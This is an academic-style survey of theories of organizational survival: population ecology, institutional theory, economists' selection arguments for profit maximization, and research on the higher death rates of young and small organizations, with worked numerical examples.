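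In one of their examples, the owners of a building need No Smoking signs whether or not anyone enforces them, because without signs they risk a charge of negligence. In another, companies commission econometric analyses that perhaps nobody reads or believes. The analyses reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. These examples complicate the ecologists' 1984 argument, because an organization whose documents are partly for show could be accountable without being reliable.

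Conforming can also get in the way of the work. A university that hires a Nobel laureate gains prestige but gets less teaching for its money. Meyer and Rowan thought organizations cope by *decoupling*, which means keeping the formal structure in place for outsiders while staff do the work in whatever way is practical. Managers of a decoupled organization also avoid close inspection, which would reveal the gap. For example, schools took care over teachers' credentials and paid less attention to measures of what pupils had learned. (American schools test their pupils much more now than they did in 1977.)

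Conformity should matter most where outsiders can't easily judge the product. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to tell whether a school has taught its graduates well. Conformity should therefore help schools and hospitals survive more than it helps craft breweries. Meyer and Rowan predicted that conforming organizations would last longer even if they were no more efficient. They had no survival data, but they suggested tests, such as whether having a personnel department predicts survival in places where most organizations have one.

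### Three pressures to conform

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that the state and the professions had replaced competition as the main forces making organizations more bureaucratic. They described three kinds of pressure that make organizations alike.

*Coercive* pressure comes from outsiders who can make demands, such as governments and investors. A charity might rewrite its financial rules because a foundation won't fund it otherwise.

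*Mimetic* pressure is the temptation to copy others when nobody is sure what works. A hospital that doesn't know how to shorten its waiting lists may copy a famous hospital's booking system without evidence that the system caused that hospital's success.

*Normative* pressure comes from professions. Meyer and Rowan, for example, had already described how psychologists developed a theory of choosing staff and certified specialists in it, after which personnel departments appeared in all sorts of organizations.

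DiMaggio and Powell found it paradoxical that rational people make their organizations more alike by trying to change them. Much of this change counts as adaptation, and some of it is also striving. The charity's director rewrites the rules so that the charity will survive, but the hospital's managers may copy the booking system without thinking about survival.

### Conversion or replacement

Ecologists would expect a population to become more uniform mainly because the organizations that don't fit die and better-fitting ones take their place.

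An anecdote about the origins of the 1983 article illustrates the difference. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, Powell used to see colorfully dressed students dash into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes. If no student had changed, and recruiters had hired only those who already dressed in muted business clothes, the new employees would have looked just as uniform.

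To tell whether existing organizations changed or selection replaced them, researchers have to follow the same organizations over time. Suppose that 20 of a region's 100 hospitals have a patient-safety department, and that ten years later 90 of 100 do. If nearly all of the 70 additional departments are in hospitals that were already open at the start, the increase came mainly from existing hospitals adding departments. If nearly all are in new hospitals that replaced closed ones, it came mainly from selection.

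But replacement wouldn't refute institutional theory. The new hospitals may have opened with safety departments because their founders were conforming. Meyer and Rowan also claimed that organizations fail when they depart from accepted forms, which amounts to selection. To find out why the old hospitals closed, researchers would need to compare hospitals that did equally good work and differed only in whether they conformed.

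Conversion would not necessarily contradict ecological theory either, because a hospital can add a safety department without changing its core, especially if the department has little to do with the wards. The two theories conflict only over core changes. One example is the conversion of American health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which provide medical care to members for a fixed fee, from nonprofit to for-profit status after a radical shift in their surroundings. Singh and Lumsden cite a 1989 study by Ginsberg and Buchholtz, which found that older HMOs took longer to convert than younger ones, as ecologists would expect. But existing HMOs did make a core change under outside pressure, as institutional theorists would expect.

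Some evidence also suggests that survival and performance have different causes. In a 1986 study of local newspapers, Carroll and Huo found that political turmoil affected how many newspapers were founded and how many failed, but not their circulation. Customers and competitors had more effect on circulation than on foundings and failures. This fits the institutional view, although political turmoil can close a newspaper for reasons unrelated to conformity.

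### Density dependence

In 1986 Hannan combined the two theories in a model based on *density*, the number of organizations in a population. When a form is rare, founders have to justify the form itself as well as their own plans. The first people to open a craft brewery in a country, for example, probably had to explain to bankers what one was. Each additional brewery makes the next one easier to explain, until people take craft breweries for granted and further growth adds hardly any legitimacy. But each one also competes for drinkers, staff and money, and this competition keeps intensifying as more breweries open.

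As density rises, the founding rate should therefore first rise and then fall, while the death rate should first fall and then rise.

Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, tested the prediction about foundings on American national labor unions between 1836 and 1985. They used this equation:

λ = N^α × exp(βN² + γ₁B + γ₂B² + π′x)

Here λ is the founding rate, N is the number of existing unions, B is the number founded in the previous year, and x stands for other conditions, such as the historical period and the level of immigration. Hannan and Freeman predicted that α would be positive and β negative. The N^α term then dominates when N is small, so the rate rises with N until it peaks at N = √(−α/2β), after which the N² term dominates and the rate falls.

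Their team searched official lists, directories and labor histories for every national union that had ever existed, however briefly. They counted 479 foundings, excluding unions formed by merger or breakaway. The number of unions grew rapidly from about 1881 to 1905 and peaked at 211 in 1954. Foundings had peaked half a century earlier, with 19 each in 1897 and 1903.

In the model that includes immigration, α was 0.423 and β was −0.000021, so the founding rate peaks when there are about 100 unions. The table shows what these estimates imply if everything else stays the same.

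| Unions in existence | Founding rate, compared with the rate at 10 unions |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.2 |
| 150 | 2.0 |
| 211 (the highest number reached) | 1.4 |
| 260 (never reached) | 1.0 |

Recent foundings had a similar effect. The founding rate was highest after a year with about 15 foundings, at 2.3 times the rate after a year with none. This fits Delacroix and Carroll's idea that founders copy one another.

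Hannan and Freeman also tried adding wages, business failures, patents, railroad construction and several other measures of economic conditions, but none removed the effect of density. Still, this is one population with one long rise in numbers, so it is hard to rule out some other slow change over the same period. They ran into this problem when they separated craft unions, which organize by occupation, from industrial unions, which organize all the production workers at a site. With 50 industrial unions in existence, new craft unions appeared at about 29% of the rate when there were none. But industrial unions surged only once, in the 1930s, so they couldn't tell from the data whether industrial unions or something else about the period had discouraged craft unions.

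For death rates, the model in its usual form is:

μ = exp(c + θ₁N + θ₂N²), with θ₁ < 0 and θ₂ > 0

The negative θ₁ represents legitimacy and the positive θ₂ represents competition. During the 150 years, 203 unions disbanded and another 270 merged or were absorbed. In a companion study, Hannan and Freeman found that, as predicted, the disbanding rate fell as density rose from low levels, then increased at high levels.

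An encyclopedia entry, *Organizations, Demography of*, calls this pair of patterns a major discovery and says that research on many kinds of populations supports it. In 1990 Singh and Lumsden also judged the evidence strong, but they listed several studies, of California wineries, American telephone companies and voluntary organizations in Toronto, in which death rates didn't follow the predicted curve. Glenn Carroll and Hannan replied that such studies lacked data on the population's early years, when legitimacy should matter most.

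This is probably part of the explanation. A study that begins when a form is already common can't detect how the form benefited from becoming common. But some of the telephone data went back to fairly early years, and even then deaths rose with the number of companies from the start. Missing years also don't explain why θ₂ sometimes had the wrong sign. And if incomplete histories are the problem, it is puzzling that some of the same studies found the predicted pattern for foundings.

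### Did anyone measure legitimacy?

In 1989 the institutional theorist Lynne Zucker objected that ecologists had counted organizations, found a curve, and attributed one side of it to legitimacy and the other to competition without measuring either. Using the Dutch fur industry as her example, she also suggested that death rates might rise at high density because a form loses legitimacy, even if competition doesn't increase.

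Carroll and Hannan answered that institutional theorists also treat legitimacy indirectly, and that researchers don't need to observe it. They had a point about their critics' practice, but that point doesn't make the interpretation more likely to be true.

The 1987 union article contains another explanation for the rising side of the curve. People often learn how to run a certain kind of organization by working in one, so existing organizations train the founders of new ones. More unions would then lead to more foundings even if the public's opinion of unions never changed. Singh and Lumsden make a similar point about semiconductor firms, where early growth may mostly reflect people learning and copying technical skills. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a measure of legitimacy that doesn't depend on counting organizations, such as how often bankers turn down founders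 because the bankers don't understand the organizational form.

Counting also treats every organization as an equal competitor. The International Association of Siderographers, founded in 1899 for skilled printers of currency and stock certificates, never had more than 300 members, but it adds as much to N as a union with a million. Hannan and Freeman had reasons for counting this way. The Siderographers organized all the workers they wanted to, so their union's small size didn't make it a failure. The number of unions also leveled off about 40 years before total membership took off, so the two clearly have different causes. These reasons show that the number of unions is worth explaining, but not that a tiny union competes as strongly with its rivals as a giant one.

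An alternative is to weight each organization by its size, which gives a measure called *population mass*. Barnett and Amburgey (1990) did this for early American telephone companies. When they included mass and density in the same model, the predicted density pattern didn't appear. Small changes to the model changed the results a great deal, so the study doesn't show that mass is the better measure, but it does make it risky to treat the density curve as a law that holds for every population.

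### Legitimacy and survival in Toronto

Singh, Tucker and House came closer to testing legitimacy itself in a 1986 study of voluntary social service organizations in Toronto. They reported that organizations that gained external legitimacy and institutional support had a significantly lower death rate. For a charity, such support might include official registration or a listing in a directory that donors use.

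This is good evidence for Meyer and Rowan's claim that outside acceptance helps organizations survive. It does less to answer Zucker, because it concerns the acceptance of individual organizations, while the density model is about the acceptance of a whole form. Outsiders may also tend to endorse organizations that are already well run, in which case some of the apparent benefit would come from good management.

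Later work on these organizations found that government policies affected foundings and deaths, and that both favorable and unfavorable policies made existing organizations more likely to change. Conversion and selection were therefore going on in the same population.

### Why online communities have similar rules

Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, used both theories to study online communities, a much newer kind of organization. Many of these communities have similar rules, and the researchers wanted to know whether similar problems, such as spam and abusive members, fully explain why. They interviewed 40 leaders of Reddit forums, fan-run wikis on Fandom, and servers in the Fediverse, a decentralized network of social media sites. They deliberately recruited leaders from clusters of communities with similar rules.

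They identified seven processes by which communities adopt rules. Leaders used rules to solve practical problems, but also to show other communities that their own was legitimate, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect. Leaders also used rules to set their communities apart, which fits the more ecological idea that organizations can avoid direct competition by serving different audiences. Earlier research had found that communities on the same topic can even help one another if their norms differ. Adding another such community might then increase legitimacy without adding much competition, an effect that a simple count of communities would not show.

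Leaders often changed rules when a community was growing or shrinking, but their decisions also depended on how much work its volunteers could take on. A forum with only two moderators may keep an outdated rule because nobody has time to rewrite it. That looks like structural inertia, but it has little to do with the reproducible routines in the 1984 argument.

Kiene and colleagues used the two theories to interpret what leaders told them, not to test one against the other. Interviews are a good way to learn why leaders adopted a rule, and these provide clear examples of existing communities changing to gain acceptance. But they can't show how many communities with unusual rules died out. To learn that, researchers would need to follow a whole population of communities from the beginning, including those that nobody joined.

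## The economists' position: surviving firms behave as if they maximized profit

Unlike institutional theorists, many economists expect surviving organizations to be about as efficient as possible, at least where firms compete. Economics textbooks usually assume that firms maximize profit, although few owners know enough to do this deliberately. A café owner, for example, can only guess how many customers she would lose by charging 20 cents more for coffee.

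Economists have often appealed to selection to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. Armen Alchian did so in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953. Alchian claimed much less than Friedman, though people often treat their arguments as the same.

### Alchian: a positive profit is enough

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that nobody can follow the instruction "maximize profit" when the future is uncertain. Suppose a brewery would earn a small, steady profit by carrying on as before, while opening a second taproom might double its profit or bankrupt it. The owners may prefer one option, but they can't use the instruction to decide between them.

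In Alchian's view, a firm's survival depends on whether it actually makes a profit, not on whether its owners planned carefully, copied a neighbor or got lucky. The profit doesn't have to be the highest possible, because a firm only needs to do better than its actual competitors.

In one of his examples, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might call them wise. If the gas moves to another road, some of the stranded travelers can start again, so the pattern of traffic shifts although nobody has changed direction. (Language-model agents could go through the same sorting without knowing what earns them money.)

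Alchian concluded that economists can predict how an industry will change without knowing what anyone in it intends. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says in a survey that he won't change the size of his workforce. Firms that already use more machinery and fewer workers will have lower costs, so they are more likely to survive, and the average firm will end up using less labor.

Alchian thought business people copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common rather than act at random. Customary profit margins and advertising policies spread this way. Copies are often imperfect, but a mistake is occasionally an improvement. He compared imitation to inheritance and innovation to mutation, so his full argument involves selection by copying as well as by survival.

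This process can improve an industry, but Alchian doubted that it would lead firms to the best possible way of operating. The market can select only among methods that firms have tried. Trial and error may not help much either, because when conditions keep changing, a firm can't tell whether its latest experiment caused its results.

### Friedman: maximizing as a working assumption

Friedman thought economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. The leaves on a tree, he wrote, grow roughly where they would if each were trying to get as much sunlight as possible. Leaves don't try to do anything, but they grow better in sunny places, so the assumption predicts fairly well where to find them.

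Friedman argued that firms similarly behave as if they knew their costs and their customers' demand and chose the most profitable course. A firm may act from habit or chance, but if its behavior happens to match what a well-informed profit maximizer would do, it will prosper and expand. Otherwise it will tend to lose money and will last only if somebody keeps funding it. He concluded that this selection helps to justify modeling firms as maximizers. He gave even more weight to the fact that economists had used the assumption countless times without finding its predictions contradicted, though he admitted that this evidence was hard to document.

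Alchian claimed that surviving firms have done better than their rivals, and Friedman that they do nearly as well as any firm could. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes a 1951 article in which Stephen Enke tried to get from the first claim to the second. Enke argued that where firms compete actively, only those close to the optimum will survive in the long run. This is plausible for a city with 300 cafés, where somebody has probably tried most ways of running one, but much less so for a village with a single café.

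Later summaries often miss this distinction. The HET Website, for instance, credits Alchian with the view that only profit maximizers survive in the long run, although he complained in the article itself that people confuse positive profits with maximum profits. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists praise the article for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defense of maximization.

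### What the selection argument needs

In his doctoral work at Yale, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument using simple models of an industry whose firms undergo selection. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalls that Friedman's conclusion turned out to depend on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned.

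Friedman's argument works only if firms have some of the inertia that ecologists expect selection to favor. If cafés guessed their prices afresh each January, the failure of those that guessed badly would not improve the next year's prices.

Profitable firms also have to expand. If the owners of the best-run café take all the profits out of the business, the café stays the same size and most people keep buying their coffee elsewhere.

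Even if profitable firms do expand, selection can take a long time. Suppose maximizers start with 10% of an industry's capital and grow at 5% a year, while everyone else grows at 3%. The maximizers will own half the capital after about 114 years. By then, customers and technology will probably have changed so much that a different way of running the business is the most profitable.

Finally, as Alchian had recognized, selection acts only on existing behaviors, so it can't make maximizers common in an industry that has none.

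### Nelson and Winter's routines

Winter later worked with Richard Nelson on a theory that includes these requirements. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, describe firms by their capabilities and decision rules instead of assuming that they maximize anything. A firm's *routines* are its regular ways of doing things, such as producing goods, setting prices and deciding how much to invest. Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes because routines last and shape what the firm does.

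In this theory, a firm's routines determine how it responds to the market, and those responses determine its profit. Profitable firms reinvest and grow, so their routines control a larger share of the industry even if no other firm copies them. Firms also search for better routines, which gives selection new routines to act on.

Nelson and Winter built a model in which Friedman's conclusion holds. Prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, so one way of operating is always the most profitable. Firms that use it have the most to reinvest and eventually dominate. But Nelson and Winter warned that the most profitable rule may change with market conditions.

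An industry's own growth can change those conditions. Suppose breweries that use a rare hop are the most profitable while the hop is cheap. As they expand, they drive up its price until breweries with plainer recipes earn more. Those breweries then expand, demand for the hop falls, and the cycle can begin again. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that when firms' growth changes prices in this way, an industry may never reach a stable state, and inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones. If the industry did reach a stable state, only profit maximizers would remain.

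Winter thinks a good theory of the firm should identify when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption. That seems a fairer standard than asking whether the assumption is true in general. The assumption may work well for predicting how hundreds of wheat farms will respond to a higher fertilizer price, and badly for predicting what a large hospital will do next year.

### Why the highest expected profit can lead to ruin

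Uncertainty creates another problem for Friedman's argument, because the policy with the highest expected profit may be a poor way to survive. Suppose a firm can invest in a venture that is equally likely to gain 80% or lose 60% each year. The expected gain is 10% a year (0.5 × 80% − 0.5 × 60%), so a firm that maximizes expected profit should stake all its capital every year.

But gains and losses multiply. One good year and one bad year turn $100 into $100 × 1.8 × 0.4 = $72, a loss of 28% over two years, or about 15% a year. In the long run good and bad years will be about equally common, so the firm's capital will shrink at roughly this rate.

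A firm that stakes only a quarter of its capital each year gains 20% in a good year and loses 15% in a bad one. One good year and one bad year turn $100 into $102, so the firm grows by about 1% a year. The table shows what both firms have after 20 years if they start with $100.

| | Stakes everything | Stakes a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected capital | $673 | $164 |
| Capital after ten good and ten bad years | $3.74 | $122 |
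| Chance of having more than $100 | 13% | 59% |

The first firm's expected capital is high because of a few extremely lucky outcomes. The luckiest is 20 good years in a row, which would leave the firm with over $12 million, but the chance of this is about one in a million.

In this example a firm's capital grows fastest if it stakes about 21% each year, and shrinks in the long run if it stakes more than about 42%. Economists call the policy that maximizes long-run growth the *Kelly rule*, after a 1956 article on repeated betting. A cautious firm could follow it without having heard of it.

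### When profit maximizers almost all fail

The venture example leaves out owners who want to take money out of the firm. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, built a model around that decision. An entrepreneur raises capital from investors and runs a firm whose earnings vary at random. He chooses how much risk to take and when to pay money out, and the firm fails if its capital falls to zero. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all payouts, counting later ones for less:

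E ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dW(t)

Here r is the interest rate, W(t) is the total paid out by time t, and T is the time when the firm fails.

Dutta and Radner also assume that every course of action carries some risk, and that extra capital brings diminishing returns. Capital kept in the firm protects it against a run of losses, but beyond some point the owners would rather have the cash. A profit-maximizing entrepreneur therefore pays out everything above a fixed level. Since the firm's capital never rises above that level, a long enough run of losses will eventually wipe it out. They prove that such a firm is certain to fail, and that its expected lifetime is finite.

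An entrepreneur who pays out less can escape this. Suppose a firm starts with capital y and has average yearly earnings m with variance s. If it pays out a constant amount w each year, and w is less than m, its chance of never failing is:

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s)

For example, suppose a firm starts with $1 million and earns $100,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $300,000. The interest rate is 5%. In the simplest version of the model, a profit-maximizing owner pays out everything above about $1.2 million. The expected payouts are worth about $1.8 million at the start, and the firm lasts 48 years on average. If the owner instead pays out $70,000 a year, the expected payouts are worth about $1.07 million, but the firm has a 49% chance of never failing.

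Friedman could reply that investors would refuse to fund the second owner. Dutta and Radner answer that investors often will fund such owners, because the best opportunities are scarce and investors with money left over have to accept lower returns elsewhere. An owner with an unusually good business can match those lower returns without maximizing profit. If new firms keep arriving, the ones that never fail accumulate while the maximizers keep failing, so after a long time practically none of the survivors are maximizers. The selection argument holds in this model only if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit.

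This is almost the reverse of Nelson and Winter's result, partly because Nelson and Winter use "profit" to mean what a firm earns, while Dutta and Radner use it to mean what the firm's owners receive. In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm that maximized its earnings would never pay anything out, which would help it survive but give its owners nothing.

Winter's point about time also applies to Dutta and Radner's argument. Only about one in five new American businesses reaches twenty years, so most will close long before differences in payout policy determine which ones survive. As Dutta and Radner acknowledge, takeovers could also remove owners who hoard cash, although takeovers are expensive. Still, their work shows that competition for investors' money alone isn't enough to make Friedman's argument hold.

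The most common type of firm can also differ from the type that holds the most wealth. Dutta and Radner describe a 1992 model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim at survival come to outnumber profit maximizers, but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. The venture example gives a similar result for a while, if the industry has enough firms and their outcomes are independent. Most firms that stake everything are soon nearly ruined, but a lucky few become enormous.

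### Do markets select investors with accurate beliefs?

A firm that doesn't maximize profit can last as long as somebody is willing to fund it. Blume and Easley note that investors with accurate beliefs would never fund such a firm if they could trade claims on every possible outcome. If some investors are mistaken, the firm's survival depends on whether those investors avoid losing their wealth.

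In 1992 Blume and Easley modeled traders who each follow a rule for how much of their wealth to save and how to divide the savings among investments. The market favors the rule that makes a trader's share of total wealth grow fastest, which is to save at least as large a fraction as anyone else and divide the savings in proportion to the true probability that each investment pays off. Some rational traders prefer a different balance of risk and reward, and they can lose everything to traders whose rules aren't rational.

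A coin-tossing example shows why accuracy helps. Ana correctly believes that a coin is fair, and Ben believes that it lands heads 60% of the time. Each bets their savings on heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe. Every head multiplies Ben's wealth relative to Ana's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and every tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. One head and one tail therefore reduce his relative wealth by 4%, and 50 of each reduce it by 87%. But if Ben saves 98% of his wealth each round and Ana saves only 95%, he gains about 2% on her with each pair of one head and one tail.

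Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, studied traders who choose their savings and investments to suit their preferences. Their main results assume *complete markets*, in which people can trade claims on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley also assume that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. If all the traders are equally patient and some have accurate beliefs, only those with accurate beliefs keep any wealth in the long run, whatever the traders' attitudes to risk. The others lose their wealth because they give up claims on futures they think impossible, and one of those futures happens.

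Accurate traders can lose when markets are incomplete. Suppose overoptimistic traders bid up the price of shares. Traders with accurate beliefs may reasonably decide that saving isn't worthwhile at those prices and spend more now. Their wealth then shrinks, and the optimists end up owning the market. Real markets are incomplete, since a brewery, for example, can't insure itself against its customers losing interest in beer. The results for complete markets are therefore a better guide to the conditions selection needs than to what it usually achieves.

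### What survival reveals about a firm's aims

A firm that has lasted has either covered its costs or found someone to fund its losses. As with the sturdy breweries, its survival is weak evidence of what its owners wanted. The firm that pays out $70,000 a year might belong to a woman determined to leave it to her children, or to someone who keeps to the figure her father chose.

Survival is also weak evidence that a firm is well designed. *A Tale of Two Classics* compares Friedman's defense to naive adaptationism in biology, the habit of assuming that a trait exists because selection favored it. A careful biologist treats selection as one hypothesis and tests it against others, such as chance.

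Chance can explain why some firms survive for a very long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. The game takes no skill, and each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. Alchian reports that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. (With play on every day of the year, the formula for coin tossing gives closer to 80 and 8.) To credit a hundred-year-old firm's survival to anything but luck, we would have to know how many similar firms started and how large their risks were.

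## Do young and small organizations die more, and why?

We need to know what risks a survivor faced to judge how lucky it was, and those risks usually change with age. *The risk of death in newborn businesses during the first years* (Prieto, Sarabia and Calderín-Ojeda, 2020) examined 35 yearly cohorts of American business locations, from 1977 to 2011, and found that the death rate generally fell over their first five years, as it did in Florida.

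Ecologists call the higher death rate of young organizations the *liability of newness*, and that of small ones the *liability of smallness*. Old organizations might die less often because their staff have learned their work, because the weaker organizations founded alongside them have already died, or because they have saved money and grown. The people who run an organization are responsible for much more of its survival under some of these explanations than under others.

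### Why newness might be dangerous

Stinchcombe introduced the liability of newness in 1965 and gave four reasons for it. People in a new organization have to learn unfamiliar jobs, usually without a predecessor to teach them. They also have to work out how their jobs fit together and how to reward good work, which takes time and causes mistakes. Many of them are strangers who have no particular reason to trust one another yet. Finally, the organization has no loyal customers, so it has to win them from competitors that people already know.

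A new restaurant might hire a good cook and a good manager and still serve cold food for a month because nobody has decided who tells the kitchen that a table is ready. That problem should disappear as the staff get used to working together, and a team that had already run a restaurant together might avoid it. But even an experienced team has to persuade diners to leave a place they like. Singh and Lumsden describe failing to draw business away from established competitors as a key cause of early death.

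Hannan and Freeman's 1984 theory also predicts that death rates fall with age, because it assumes that an organization's structure becomes more reproducible as it gets older.

### Dissolution and merger

In 1983 John Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan tested for the liability of newness among American national labor unions, semiconductor makers and newspaper publishers. They found it in all three, but the pattern depended on whether organizations dissolved or disappeared in a merger.

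Stinchcombe's reasons mostly concern dissolution. They explain why a young chip maker might run out of customers, but not why a larger company might buy it for its promising design. Counting both dissolutions and takeovers as deaths can therefore hide a trend, as it did in BCG's figures for the financial crisis. If dissolutions became rarer with age while takeovers became more common, the total might hardly change.

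Hannan later found a different pattern in American national unions from 1836 to 1985, where the risks of disbanding, absorption into another union and merger all fell steadily with age. The formula earlier researchers had used to describe the decline fit less well than several others, so the direction of the effect was clearer than its exact shape.

### The liability of adolescence

Some organizations seem to be fairly safe at first. In 1990 Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler studied West German businesses registered with Munich's Chamber of Commerce. The businesses' death rate rose after founding, peaked at about 0.018 a month, and then fell. Brüderl and Schüssler called this pattern the *liability of adolescence*.

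Mark Fichman and Daniel Levinthal explained the pattern in 1991 as the end of a honeymoon. Founders usually start with some money and supporters who trust them. A bakery that has $60,000 in the bank and loses $5,000 a month can stay open for a year even if it is hopeless. Its risk of closing rises as the money runs out, and falls again if the owners find more money or start making a profit. Ruef's *Unpacking the Liability of Aging* (2002) cites an estimate from the dot-com period that over half of internet start-ups would run out of capital within two years.

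Ruef also suggests a different explanation. Founders often take months or years to hire employees or deliver their first product, and each step can expose a weakness in the idea or the founders. The risk might therefore peak when several steps come close together, regardless of how much money is left. He complains that researchers have usually inferred the honeymoon from the shape of the curve without measuring resources. A better test would record how much money each founder started with and check whether businesses with more money enter the dangerous period later.

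Supporters of the two liabilities agree that death rates fall in the long run, and disagree mainly about the first months. Yearly counts are a poor way to settle this. Prieto and colleagues found signs that the risk rose at first in some cohorts, but they had only one count per year. They fitted nine curves to these counts, so their conclusion about the first months depends on the shapes of the curves that fitted best.

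### Following ventures from the first steps

More seriously, public registers miss the many attempts that end before the founders register anything. Stinchcombe was largely concerned with this early period, when founders are still looking for money, people and a workable plan.

Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *“The liability of newness” revisited*, used an American survey that began following ventures much closer to their start. Interviewers screened 31,845 adults in 2005 to find people trying to start a business, then interviewed those people every year until 2011. Respondents gave the month when they took steps such as buying materials or earning their first revenue. Yang and Aldrich analyzed 1,030 of these ventures. They dated each one from when the founders began working on it, and counted it as dead when the respondent had quit and nobody else was still involved.

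About half of the ventures ended during the study. The death rate was highest at the start, at 0.031 a month, and fell to 0.015 by the fortieth month, so there was no initial period of low risk. At a steady 0.031 a month, about 31% of ventures would end within a year. Yang and Aldrich give their highest rate as 0.026 when they compare their results with the Munich study, but both figures are well above the Munich peak of 0.018. The two studies cover different countries and periods, which could explain part of the gap.

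The interviewers couldn't find every venture on its first day. A venture found at ten months old must have survived that long, so counting those months as time at risk would make early life look too safe. Yang and Aldrich therefore counted each venture's time at risk only from when the interviewers found it. This removes the bias, but the estimate for the first few months then depends on the ventures found almost immediately.

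Yang and Aldrich also compared what founders had at the beginning with what they did afterwards. Only a few starting conditions reduced the risk of death. Ventures were more likely to survive if their founders later raised more money, established routines and gained public recognition. On average, ventures received about $33,000 in the first year and $62,000 after that. Yang and Aldrich measured routines by whether founders had begun a business plan, signed an ownership agreement, or retained an accountant or a lawyer, and measured recognition by steps such as joining a trade association or registering with a government agency.

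This is good evidence for the adaptation position, at least in an organization's first years. Some of it could also support institutional theory, since registering as a business and joining a trade association make a venture look legitimate. But founders probably put more money and effort into ventures that are already going well. Yang and Aldrich partly controlled for this using whether a venture had revenue and whether the revenue exceeded its expenses, but they couldn't record everything that founders knew, such as how enthusiastic a potential customer had sounded on the phone. A venture at this stage is also often little more than one person's work, so it ends when that person stops. Founders' effort may matter much less to the survival of a hospital with 3,000 staff.

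### Can sorting explain the falling death rate?

A cohort's death rate can fall over time even if none of its organizations improve, because the riskiest ones tend to die first, as with the sturdy and fragile breweries. If half of a cohort dies at 30% a year and the other half at 5%, the overall rate falls from 17.5% in the first year to about 9.5% in the sixth.

Two groups, each with a constant risk of death, can together reproduce the death rates of a real cohort. The table's middle column shows the death rates of American business locations in the 2011 cohort, calculated from counts reported by Prieto and colleagues. The right-hand column shows what the rates would be if 20% of the locations had a 55% chance of dying each year and the other 80% had a 10% chance.

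| Year of life | 2011 cohort | Two groups with unchanging risks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19.3% | 19.0% |
| Second | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Third | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| Fourth | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| Fifth | 10.2% | 10.7% |

A model with three adjustable numbers can easily match a smoothly falling curve, so the close match doesn't mean that American businesses really come in two fixed types. A theory in which every business improves with age could match the same figures, so we can't tell from the figures alone which theory is right.

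But sorting can't explain a rising death rate. The riskiest organizations tend to die first, which pulls the rate down. If the rate in a cohort goes up, at least some of its members must be in more danger than before. The early rise in the Munich data is therefore better evidence of a real change in risk than the later fall. The rise could still reflect record-keeping, for example if owners who gave up took a few months to cancel their registrations.

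Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring the differences between organizations. If breweries with experienced founders die less, they can compare breweries of different ages whose founders had the same experience. Singh and Lumsden note that adding such measures changed how death rates varied with age in several studies. They also report that Hannan used models that allow for unmeasured differences and still found that death rates fell with age. These models weaken the objection but do not remove it, because they require an assumption about how the unmeasured differences vary across the population.

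### Survival as a random walk

In 1991 Levinthal showed that death rates can fall with age even if all organizations start identical and never learn. In his model, an organization's capital goes up and down at random, and it dies when the capital runs out.

For example, suppose an organization has a 25% chance each year of gaining one unit of capital, a 25% chance of losing one, and a 50% chance of keeping the same amount. The table shows the yearly death rate for organizations that start with one, two or three units.

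| Year of life | One unit at the start | Two units at the start | Three units at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 16.7% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Third | 12.5% | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| Fourth | 10.0% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Fifth | 8.3% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| Seventh | 6.3% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Tenth | 4.5% | 3.8% | 2.7% |

Organizations that start with one unit have a liability of newness. Their death rates are fairly close to those of the Florida businesses, which fell from 23% to 10% over five years. Organizations that start with more units have a liability of adolescence, and the more units they start with, the later their risk of death peaks. The same random process therefore produces both patterns.

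After ten years, about a third of the organizations that began with one unit are still alive, and they now have three units on average. They are safer than when they began only because they have been lucky enough to gain units. If one of them fell back to one unit, it would be in as much danger as when it opened.

Researchers could test Levinthal's model against explanations based on learning by comparing organizations with the same savings but different ages. In the model, a two-year-old bakery and a twenty-year-old bakery with equal savings are equally likely to close. If the older bakery's staff have learned something useful, it should be safer. The test requires financial records, which rarely survive for the long historical populations that ecologists like to study.

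In 2011 Gaël Le Mens, Hannan and László Pólos traced the different curves to how much competition an organization faces when it starts. Changing the odds in the random walk shows roughly how this could work. Weak competition makes gains more likely than losses, so capital builds up and the risk of failure soon falls. Strong competition makes losses more likely, so the risk rises until the organization learns to compete with its rivals, which gives the adolescent curve.

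This is an attractive way to reconcile findings that seemed to conflict, but a theory that can produce several different curves is hard to refute if researchers apply it after seeing the data. To test it, they would have to measure competition at founding first, and then predict which curve each population will follow.

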